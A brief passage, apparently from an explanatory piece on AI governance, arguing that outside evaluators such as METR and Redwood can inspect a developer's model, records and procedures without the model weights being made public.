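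METR and Redwood needed to work inside OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but they did not need the company to publish its model weights. A developer can therefore keep a model's weights private for good reasons and still let outsiders inspect the model, its records and the company's procedures.
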